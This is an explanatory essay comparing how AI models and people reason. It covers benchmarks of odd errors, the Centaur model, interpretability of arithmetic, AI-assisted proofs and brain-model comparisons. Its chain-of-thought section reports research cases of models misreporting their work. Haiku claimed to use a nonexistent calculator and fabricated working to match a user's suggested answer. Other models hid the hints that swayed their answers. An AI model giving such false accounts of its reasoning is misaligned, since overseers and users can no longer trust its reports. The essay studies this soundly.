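These experiments are from 2024 or earlier, and the models in them are long out of date. The best current collection of odd mistakes is *Humanity's First Exam*, a test from Google DeepMind (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Its questions are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test includes a question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if the failure would look absurd in such a capable system.

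The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants, an idea similar to Lewis and Mitchell's. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. To pass a family, a model had to answer each of the four questions correctly four times, for sixteen correct answers in all. The same five models passed 85.8 per cent of the families on average. Given several attempts, they could solve every family, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so reliably.

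*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8 per cent of single answers right and passed 92.4 per cent of the families. If its mistakes had been spread randomly over the questions, it would have passed only about 70 per cent of the families, because the chance of getting sixteen answers right would be 0.978 to the power of sixteen, or 0.70. Its mistakes must therefore be concentrated in a minority of families.

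People find the exam slightly harder than its name implies. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt at the original questions, even though Kelly's team kept only questions that at least three of four raters answered correctly. The best models scored higher than that on the exam as a whole. Because the exam collects failures that people find shocking, it can't show how common such failures are compared with mistakes that a person might also make, which limits its use as evidence of how alike people and machines are.

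Most of the shocking mistakes that models now make are errors in visual perception, which account for 73 per cent of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31 per cent of all wrong answers involve misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23 per cent involve miscounting objects. Pictures accompany 316 of the questions, or 58 per cent, so a question with a picture produced at least twice as many errors on average as one without. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text, perhaps because written reasoning cannot recover a detail that the model missed in the image.

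The older failures with text seem to have shrunk. Some of the exam's questions, like McCoy's ciphers, require a model to manipulate symbols by rule regardless of their meaning, and extra reasoning narrows the gap considerably on such tasks. But the exam doesn't compare probable answers with improbable ones, and its final version has no questions on structural analogies, so newer models may still have a weaker form of the habits that McCoy, Lewis and Mitchell found.

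People see better than machines on some tasks but not on others. Current models show consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. In the experiments for *FlowBench* (2026), people and models had to imagine a change in a scene and then judge where things were. GPT-6 Astra beat the human participants on every type of question about real scenes, but on simulated scenes, people did better than all the models without special training for the task.

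In *FlowBench*, people and models made partly similar errors. Both did worse when judging whether something lay within a given distance than when judging which of two things was closer. People's accuracy fell from 87 to 71 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra's from 94 to 86. People often answered as if nothing in the scene had moved. The people and the models answered different sets of questions, so nobody can calculate κ from these results to check whether they failed on the same scenes.

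### Centaur

In a 2025 Nature paper, Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a model they trained to predict people's choices, including their mistakes. Most developers, by contrast, want to remove human mistakes from their models.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues started with Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and wrote it all out as text. In one experiment, participants choose repeatedly between two slot machines and see how many points they win each time. The researchers left Llama's own weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the original total. They trained only the new weights, and only to predict which key the participant pressed. The training took about five days on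 a single chip.

The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing and scored the predictions with the same penalty as in pretraining, so lower is better. Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, against 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for the specialized models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. A model that always gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64 per cent would do about as well as Centaur. The equivalent probability is 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialized models. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment.

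Centaur also did well on experiments that weren't in its training data. It could predict people's choices when a story about spaceships became one about magic carpets, and when a game with two options gained a third. It predicted people's answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although Binz's group had deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training.

Centaur also shared a human weakness. In an earlier study, people who watched others play simple games like rock, paper, scissors could predict the moves of human players but struggled when an equation generated the moves. Centaur was right 64 per cent of the time about the human players and 35 per cent about the artificial ones. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that it must have picked up on something important for human cognition. This is a fair point, since a model that was simply good at finding patterns might have done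 equally well with both. But Centaur had trained on millions of human choices and none of the equation's, so it would probably have predicted the human players better whether or not it worked as people do.

### What happened without the instructions

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur had learnt shortcuts. They took the four experiments on which it had done best and altered the text in three ways. In the first, they removed the instructions but kept the record of what each participant saw and did. In the second, they removed everything except the keys pressed. In the third, they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J.

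In the third version, a system that followed the instructions should have answered J every time, and so predicted the real participants badly. Centaur still predicted them better than the psychologists' models did in all four experiments, and it did so again when the instructions were missing. Given only a list of key presses, it beat those models in two of the four. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat their last choice. However, its predictions were best with the original text, so it was using some of what they had removed.

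The instruction to answer J is a less decisive test than it seems. The transcripts still recorded the choices of real participants, who had never seen that instruction and had pressed other keys as well. Anyone trying to predict the next key would soon notice that these people weren't following the instruction, and would ignore it too. The list of key presses alone is a stronger test. It doesn't mention slot machines, trees or points, so it can't reveal what the task was, and Centaur must sometimes beat the psychologists' models without using any information about the task. This casts doubt on the claim that Centaur models thinking, and perhaps even more doubt on the psychologists' models.

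Centaur's makers didn't respond to Live Science's questions for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. The article points out that Liu and Ding didn't address Centaur's success with unfamiliar experiments. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, said the critics had tested only four tasks but had done enough "to shift the burden of proof". Binz's group has since found, in a 2026 study of post-training, that Centaur's training improved its predictions on another set of new tasks by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This makes it unlikely that Centaur merely memorized its training data, but it doesn't show that Centaur follows instructions, because a habit such as repeating one's last choice could also carry over to new tasks.

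### Predicting people and behaving like them

In most of its tests, Centaur was given the participant's actual earlier choices before it predicted each new one. This is like forecasting the weather one day at a time. A forecaster who always says that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's will be right surprisingly often, but the same rule, run for a month without checking the actual weather, predicts thirty identical days.

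Centaur's makers knew this, and also let it play some games by itself, with its own choices fed back to it. In one game with two slot machines, it averaged 54 points to people's 53 and explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), by other researchers, reports worse results on a card-sorting test in which participants have to discover a rule from feedback, and the rule changes without warning. When Centaur played alone, it was less accurate than people. It kept following rules that had stopped working, and abandoned rules that still worked, much more often than people did. So a model that was trained on human mistakes and can predict many of them may still make different ones.

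Even a model that behaved exactly like the participants might do so through different steps. In one of the memory experiments, people see letters one at a time and have to say whether each matches the letter two places back. They make mistakes because they forget. Centaur can't forget in this way, because the earlier letters are still in its input. It may predict when people will make mistakes, but it lacks the forgetting that causes them. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes the broader objection that basic limits on human cognition don't apply to Centaur, which therefore behaves wildly implausibly when researchers give it absurd instructions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) questions whether people and Centaur are doing the same experiment, since some of the original tasks used pictures or strict timing and Centaur gets only a written version. The paper proposes testing human volunteers on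 that same text.

Predicting people's choices is even weaker evidence that a model shares their motives. Many participants were playing for points or a small cash bonus, and Centaur can predict that they will choose the better slot machine without wanting the money.

Good predictions can show psychologists that there is something left to explain. Binz's group used Centaur this way on an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, produced the rule that people pick the product with more good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule was better than the explanations in the original study, but Centaur still predicted the choices more accurately. The researchers found that in all the choices Centaur got right and the rule got wrong, people had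 gone against the majority to follow a more reliable expert. A new rule that weighed the number of good ratings and the experts' reliability together predicted people's choices as well as Centaur did, and psychologists can read it and test whether people really think that way.

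## Do machines reach the same answers by the same steps?

Comparing mistakes is an indirect way to find out how a machine works. Researchers can also look inside a neural network while it answers a question, and change its activity to see how that affects the answer. This work, called interpretability, has gone furthest on simple tasks. Arithmetic suits it well because we know how schools teach people to add.

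### Adding on a clock

Someone who starts an eight-hour shift at 7 finishes at 3, because the hours start again after 12. Most people would work this out by adding 7 and 8 to get 15 and then subtracting 12, or by counting eight hours forward on a clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained very small networks to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 8 comes after 7. They trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and soon memorised these, but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, they began to get nearly all the other sums right too, so they must have learned a method.

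The network uses trigonometry. It converts each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240. Together they make 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock.

The network holds each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them using two formulas that many people learn at school:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

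sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

The cosines of 210 and 240 degrees are −0.87 and −0.5, and their sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The first formula gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90 degrees.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The right answer, 3, scores 1, but 4 is only 30 degrees away and scores nearly as high, at 0.87. The network widens the gap by using several clocks at once, with hands that move at different speeds. If the hand of a second clock moves 150 degrees for each hour, 3 still matches the total exactly and scores 1, but 4 is now 150 degrees away and scores −0.87. Over the two clocks, 3 scores 2 and 4 scores 0. The network that Nanda's group studied most closely used five such clocks.

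The evidence for this account is unusually good. When the researchers deleted the five clocks' frequencies from the network, it did no better than guessing. When they deleted the other 95 per cent instead, it did slightly better than the intact network.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this method with a slide rule, which adds by laying lengths end to end along a line. The network's method isn't wholly foreign to us, since a person who pictures the hour hand going round is also using a circle, but people don't multiply cosines to work out the time. The same trigonometry appears in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), where an image-generating network had to produce a picture of the answer. Neither network learned from human explanations of addition, so the method presumably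 comes from the task and from what such networks can easily compute.

### Six months after August

Language models also represent numbers partly as waves, even though they have read many human explanations of addition. In its survey of earlier work, *Close enough?* (2026) cites Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that language models place numbers on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. A number's height on the staircase indicates its size, and its position around the turn indicates something that repeats, such as its last digit.

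*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports wave patterns of this kind across many language models, but it also describes an experiment in which the method varied. Models that learned addition from scratch and wrote their answers in several tokens had to solve sums that wrap round at 1,000, and they developed circular representations. Models that wrote the whole answer as a single token could succeed in several ways, and whether they developed circular representations depended on the procedure that adjusted their weights. So two machines that learn the same sums may not add in the same way.

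Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to make 14, then converts 14 into February. It represents the months in a circle, but it doesn't find the answer by moving round that circle, as in clock addition. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in one layer of the network, do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

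The researchers showed this with transplants. They recorded part of the network's activity while it worked on 6 + 8, then copied it into the network while it worked on a different question about months. Llama then answered "February" about as often as it normally gets such questions right. In the opposite direction, activity from "six months after August" usually made Llama answer an unrelated sum with 14 or, oddly, 114. Llama often had the right sum even when it gave the wrong month. When it got questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, the transplant still revealed the correct total, 30 in this case, in 63 per cent of trials. Llama went wrong when converting 30 to June, a step where a person could also easily lose track.

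In outline, Llama works like the person who adds 7 and 8 to get 15, then subtracts 12. But it adds in a much less familiar way, getting 14 by combining waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The first wave separates even numbers from odd ones, and the last separates numbers by their final digit. So whether Llama takes the same steps as a person depends on how small a step we have in mind.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

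Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated the total by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other found only the last digit, by combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer.

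A child who adds in columns needs to carry a 1 to know that the first digit is 9 and not 8. Haiku gets the same information from its estimate, which can be off by several units. An estimate of 98 would also have led to 95. Parts of this are familiar, since many people know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15, and many check a bill by rounding. But people don't usually estimate the sum and calculate its last digit exactly at the same time, then combine the two to get the answer.

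The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. Its reply described the method taught in school: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But when they traced the answer again with this question in the conversation, they found the same two paths as before, so Haiku hadn't used that method. Lindsey's group explain that a model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, but learns to add by a different process, in which training strengthens whatever produces the right number. A model's explanation therefore need not match the method it used.

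Haiku also uses the path for last digits in text that doesn't look like a sum. In one case, the model had to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995, and the part of the network that combines 6 and 9 was active again. When the researchers replaced it with the part that combines 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A model that had only memorized the answer to 36 + 59 would not be expected to do this.

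Other language models may add in a way closer to the method taught in school. *Close enough?* also describes work by Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. The same survey covers work by Wen and colleagues, who explain that mistakes in ten-digit sums tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal signal for the carry over the boundary between two digits. This is a kind of carrying, but the carried quantity can drift, whereas a child either writes down the 1 or forgets it.

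### How the researchers traced the paths

A single neuron in a language model usually contributes to many unrelated tasks, so examining neurons one at a time reveals little. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes a method that instead trains a substitute for parts of the network. For Haiku, the substitute had 30 million components called features, only a few of which are active at any time. The researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, such as texts about Texas or sums with a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, they can then calculate which features raise or lower the activity of others, and draw a simplified diagram of the path from question to answer.

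The diagram describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers suppress or replace the activity in the real model that corresponds to a feature, and check whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

Lindsey's group say their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. Even in those, the diagrams capture only a small part of what happens inside the model. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, without explaining why.

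These limits matter for comparisons with people because researchers are most likely to count a tracing as successful when they recognize the steps, and a feature is easiest to label when it matches a human concept. The published cases may therefore make the model look more like us than it is. The addition study is somewhat more convincing because the method it revealed was not the one people expect.

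### Texas and the rabbit

Some of Haiku's other steps were much more familiar. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". The researchers found that activity for Dallas led to activity for Texas, which combined with activity for "capital" to produce Austin. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both the two-step method and a shortcut. People who know their state capitals well may do something similar.

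Haiku also planned its rhymes. Asked to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", it ended the second line with "rabbit". Although Haiku writes one word at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In 25 other poems, they added either "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage, and the line ended with the added word 70 per cent of the time. They found signs of planning in only about half the poems they examined, though their method might have missed some.

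In a third case, Haiku put together the first letters of four words and wrote "bomb". The researchers found that it had worked out each letter separately and represented the word as a whole only after writing it. It took even longer to recognize that the request was harmful. People can also spell out a word before they realize what it is, but they would usually notice by the last letter.

These cases show that a language model can have intermediate steps and plans, which some people had doubted. They give us less evidence about whether it gets from Dallas to Texas as we do. A model and a person may both identify Texas as an intermediate step but do so by different processes.

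### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Humans may be able to learn a method that no human uses. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that chess players might not yet have.

Researchers looked for patterns of activity inside the chess program AlphaZero that corresponded to concepts, and kept the concepts that seemed both new and teachable. They judged a concept teachable if a second program improved after studying examples of it. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles and gave them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players first tried to solve some of the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried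 new puzzles based on the same concepts.

All four players did better after studying the solutions. In the 2025 version of their study, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and a proof of concept, which is fair, because the players might have improved just by getting used to this kind of puzzle. The researchers had already removed the concepts that a second program couldn't learn, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

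The grandmasters also learned from the moves without seeing the network's calculations, so they may have found their own reasons for moves that AlphaZero chose by different means. Still, the study suggests that people can learn some of the ideas a machine develops without human help.

### What mathematicians made of AI proofs

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The problem belongs to elementary geometry, but the model solved it using algebraic number theory. Physics World quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar as saying that current models can have "original ingenious ideas".

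Shankar is also one of nine mathematicians who wrote a short, human-checked version of the argument, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Its abstract traces the argument's crucial ideas, "at least in retrospect", to earlier mathematicians. The two judgements are compatible, because people are also often original in using a known tool where nobody had thought of using it. Another of the nine, Will Sawin, spent a weekend on the proof and then wrote a paper that improved the result, according to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model Disproved a Famous Math Conjecture*. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the model's work innovative and the human improvement substantial. Evidently, people could follow the model's steps well enough to build on them.

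The Jacobian conjecture was disproved in July, and the solution looked much stranger. The conjecture is about rules that turn three numbers into three others using only addition and multiplication (it covers other quantities of numbers as well). Suppose a rule meets a technical condition which guarantees that it never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture held that the rule then never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart. Levent Alpöge, the mathematician behind the Riemann proof, announced a rule that meets the condition but still sends different points to the same place. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) notes that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the rule.

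Checking the counterexample takes very little time. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, lists three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), that the rule sends to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). But Tao writes that the formula, presented on its own, looks like "a massive miracle". For a rule of this size to satisfy the conjecture's condition, 1,329 coefficients have to cancel out, and each of its three polynomials has only 120 adjustable coefficients. Tao thinks it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would have found the formula.

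People then worked out why the rule behaves as it does. Tao's version of the explanation starts with pairs made up of a linear expression and a quadratic one, which multiply to give a cubic. Most cubics are the product of three linear factors. Any of the three can be the linear expression, with the other two multiplied together as the quadratic, so three different pairs give the same cubic. These pairs can't be close to each other, because a condition on them keeps the factor chosen as the linear expression apart from the other two. The last step is to find a slice of these pairs that has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao confirms by calculation that such a slice exists, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why it works.

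Mathematicians were therefore able to explain most of what had seemed miraculous within days. But they were explaining the answer, and Fable may have found it in a different way. Proofs published by human mathematicians also usually leave out the false starts and lucky guesses that led to them.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at present much harder to understand. Alpöge published it as computer code in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* puts its length at roughly 17 million lines, too many for any human to digest. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. Alpöge warned that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". The length alone doesn't show that the ideas are strange,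 because a Lean proof must include many steps that a mathematician would skip.

In March, before the proof existed, Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, which quotes him, expects mathematicians to spend months looking for such insights in the code. They can also compare it with an unfinished 900-page proof released the same day by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who worked on it without AI for almost twelve years. News coverage quoted in *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* says that Masullo's proof takes a completely different approach. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers the proof credible. He also called it "frankly completely outrageous"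 to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand.

Eugenia Cheng goes further and doubts that the AI proof is mathematics at all. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes her comparing it to flying to the top of Everest in a helicopter. The comparison is apt if the purpose of mathematics is the process of reaching a result. But it doesn't quite fit, because a helicopter leaves no path, while Claude and Alpöge left 17 million lines that people can study.

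### Does the written working show what influenced the answer?

A model's chain of thought doesn't always show the steps it took to reach an answer. Lindsey's group traced three examples in Haiku. In one, the model was asked for the square root of 0.64. Its written working included finding the square root of 64, and the tracing showed that it had computed this step. In another, it was asked to work out the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation.

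In the third example, the user asked about the same cosine but said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as though it were the cosine it had calculated, so that the next step would produce 4. When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku changed its working to reach those instead. When they suggested answers to the square root problem, Haiku still got the right answer.

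Tracing of this kind takes too much work to show how often a model's explanation leaves out something that influenced its answer, but researchers can measure this by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers checked 426 explanations of biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

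In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was C. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one suggested, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and the figures may well differ for current ones. The hints were also artificial, and a model could often answer the questions without much written working.

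A chain of thought can help a model reach its answer even when it leaves out some of the steps. If a model writes "carry the 1" in the middle of a long sum, it can use that 1 later. It then carries the 1 in writing, as a child does, even if it gets 15 from 6 and 9 by a quite different internal process. Similarly, a child can show us the carried 1 but can't tell us what happened in their brain when they remembered that 6 and 9 make 15.

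### Can a model detect what is happening inside it?

If a model writes that it is thinking about oceans, we can't tell from the words whether it has detected something in itself or is only writing what a person might write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem by setting the right answer in advance. He recorded the activity pattern associated with a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

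The model sometimes detected that its activity had been altered and named the right concept. *Introspection or entropy?*, which re-examines the result in other models, reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials with the best settings. This is far from reliable, but the text of the conversation contained no clue to the concept, so the model must have got the information from its own altered activity.

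Adding the pattern for oceans to that activity makes a model more likely to write "ocean" whether or not it has noticed anything, so naming the added concept is easier than it sounds. A model's report that something is wrong is harder to explain this way. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open-source models could often detect that something had happened without being able to identify it. The models then tended to guess common, concrete things such as an apple, and wrong guesses came earlier in the reply than right ones.

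Similarly, a car's warning light can come on without showing which part has failed. People may also feel that something is wrong with a room before they notice that somebody has moved the clock.

Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report that models detected a moderate share of injected concepts and never reported one when none had been injected. Models did best when playing the assistant role they learned in post-training, so the ability seems to come largely from that stage. Developers can also teach it directly. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a model with seven billion weights learned to report injected concepts, including "volcano", which was not in its training examples.

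These findings concern disturbances that researchers deliberately introduced into the model. A model that detects one may still be unable to explain how it adds 36 and 59, just as a person can feel a stone in their shoe without knowing which muscles they use to walk.

### People misreport their reasons too

We should check how well people explain their own thinking before we hold a false explanation against a machine. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that we may have little or no direct access to our higher mental processes. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have affected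 their choice when the researchers asked about it.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation infer a plausible reason for their choice rather than finding the actual cause by introspection. On this account, a shopper believes that people choose stockings for their quality, and so reports having noticed a better knit.

Johansson and Hall later asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. People often failed to notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, nevertheless call the legacy of the 1977 article mixed, because it became famous without leading to a continuing programme of experiments.

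Other psychologists thought Nisbett and Wilson had gone too far. Hurlburt's *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990) presents Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as their main opponents. Ericsson and Simon held that people can report accurately on what they are attending to, especially if they speak while they work, but are much less reliable when asked afterwards why they did something. This distinction seems sensible. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by adding 60 to 36 and then subtracting 1 can usually tell us so.

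People and models explain their answers in much the same way when a hidden influence has affected them. Shoppers who leave out the position of the stockings and models that leave out a hint both give a respectable reason instead of the real one. Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 is also a plausible theory of how somebody might have reached 95.

The parallel with people is less close for deliberate steps, because Haiku was wrong about how it did a sum of a kind that an adult could probably have described correctly. People's explanations and the model's also come from different sources. When people guess at their own reasons, they rely on what they know about people, so they are at least drawing on knowledge of their own species. A language model has learned mostly from human descriptions of human thinking, so when it lacks information about how it reached an answer, the most plausible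 explanation it can give will often be the way a person would have done it.

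## Do brain-like representations mean human-like thinking?

People and language models both misreport how they reach their answers, so some researchers instead compare a model's internal activity with brain recordings. They often find similarities. Whether these mean that the model and the brain think alike depends on how the researchers measured similarity and on what the similar parts do.

### Predicting a brain from a model

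Researchers usually compare a person's brain activity with a model's by giving both the same sentences or pictures. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) scanned five people while they listened to about five hours of podcast stories. The scanner tracked changes in blood oxygen, a rough guide to nerve activity, in tens of thousands of small blocks of brain tissue. They also ran the transcripts through language models and recorded the models' activity. One of them, GPT-2 Small, represents each word as 768 numbers at each layer.

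There is no reason why the tenth of those numbers should correspond to any particular block of brain, so a program has to find the correspondence. For each block, it looks for the weighted sum of the model's numbers that best reproduces the recorded activity:

predicted activity = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₇₆₈*x*₇₆₈

In this equation, called a linear map, the *x*s are the model's numbers and the *w*s are the weights. With so many weights, the program can fit a lot of noise, so researchers score the map on material they held back. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

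Even a perfect model wouldn't score 1, because a brain responds a little differently each time it sees the same picture, and a model that receives only the picture can't predict those differences. Researchers therefore repeat some pictures and use how well the responses agree to estimate the best score the recordings allow, called the noise ceiling. In *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (2017), a network predicted the responses of cells in the visual cortex with a correlation of 0.56, about two thirds of the noise ceiling of 0.851.

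Ceilings vary between animals. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) used recordings from two monkeys that saw each of 100 test pictures about 30 times, and their ceilings were 0.71 and 0.83. A raw score of 0.6 would be 85 per cent of the first ceiling and 72 per cent of the second. A model that reaches the ceiling predicts everything predictable in the recording, but the recording captures only a small part of what happens in the brain.

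### Early successes and a simple rival

In 2022 Caucheteux and King reported that *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*. Schrimpf and colleagues had earlier compared 43 language models with recordings of brain activity. GPT-2 XL reached the noise ceiling on one set of recordings, and models that predicted the next word better also predicted brain activity better. Schrimpf's group took this as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language.

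*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) found that a model with no information about language could do as well. Schrimpf's group had used some sentences from a passage to fit the map and others from the same passage to test it. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity shortly afterwards, partly for reasons unrelated to the words. Hadidi's group built a baseline that encoded only which sentences were close together, and it matched or beat GPT-2 XL on three sets of recordings.

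When Hadidi and colleagues held back whole passages for testing, the baseline's score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero, so the model predicted something about the brain's response to the text. However, simple features such as a word's position and the rate at which words arrived predicted that response about as well as trained language models did. They note that many other studies avoided these problems.

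Still, a language model can predict brain activity well without working the way the brain does. Antonello and Huth compared 97 sets of features taken from language software. The better a set was for predicting the next word, the better it tended to predict brain activity (the correlation was 0.85). But sets that were more useful for translating English into German also tended to predict brain activity better, and that is no reason to think the listeners were translating the podcasts they heard into German. Antonello and Huth explain that language models pick up a wide variety of facts about language, and a linear map can select whichever ones help predict brain activity.

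Monkeys provide a good test of this objection. According to *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025), models trained only on text predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques looking at photographs, in much the same pattern as in humans. Macaques have no language, so the models' success can't show that the visual cortex organizes what it sees in a language-like way. Similarly, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues found in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* that nine vision networks of different designs all predicted activity in part of the human visual cortex well after training and fitting.

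### Predicting a model from a brain

Suppose a patch of brain responds only to the size and roundness of the object in a picture. A model responds to both but also to colour, shininess and blur, and all five features vary independently. The model can predict the brain's activity perfectly, because the mapping from model to brain can give the other three features a weight of zero. But the brain's activity contains no information about those three, so it can predict size and roundness perfectly and the rest not at all, an average of 40 per cent. A test of only how well the model predicts the brain would therefore rate the model a perfect match.

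Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, tested how well vision models predict the activity of macaque neurons and how well those neurons predict the activity of the models' units. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a region that helps to recognize objects. The monkeys were shown 1,320 images of ten kinds of thing, including bears, chairs and planes, and 300 more in styles such as outlines and drawings (York University, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence*, 2026). Good vision models could explain about half the variation in the neurons' responses, but many of the models' units could not be predicted from the neurons.

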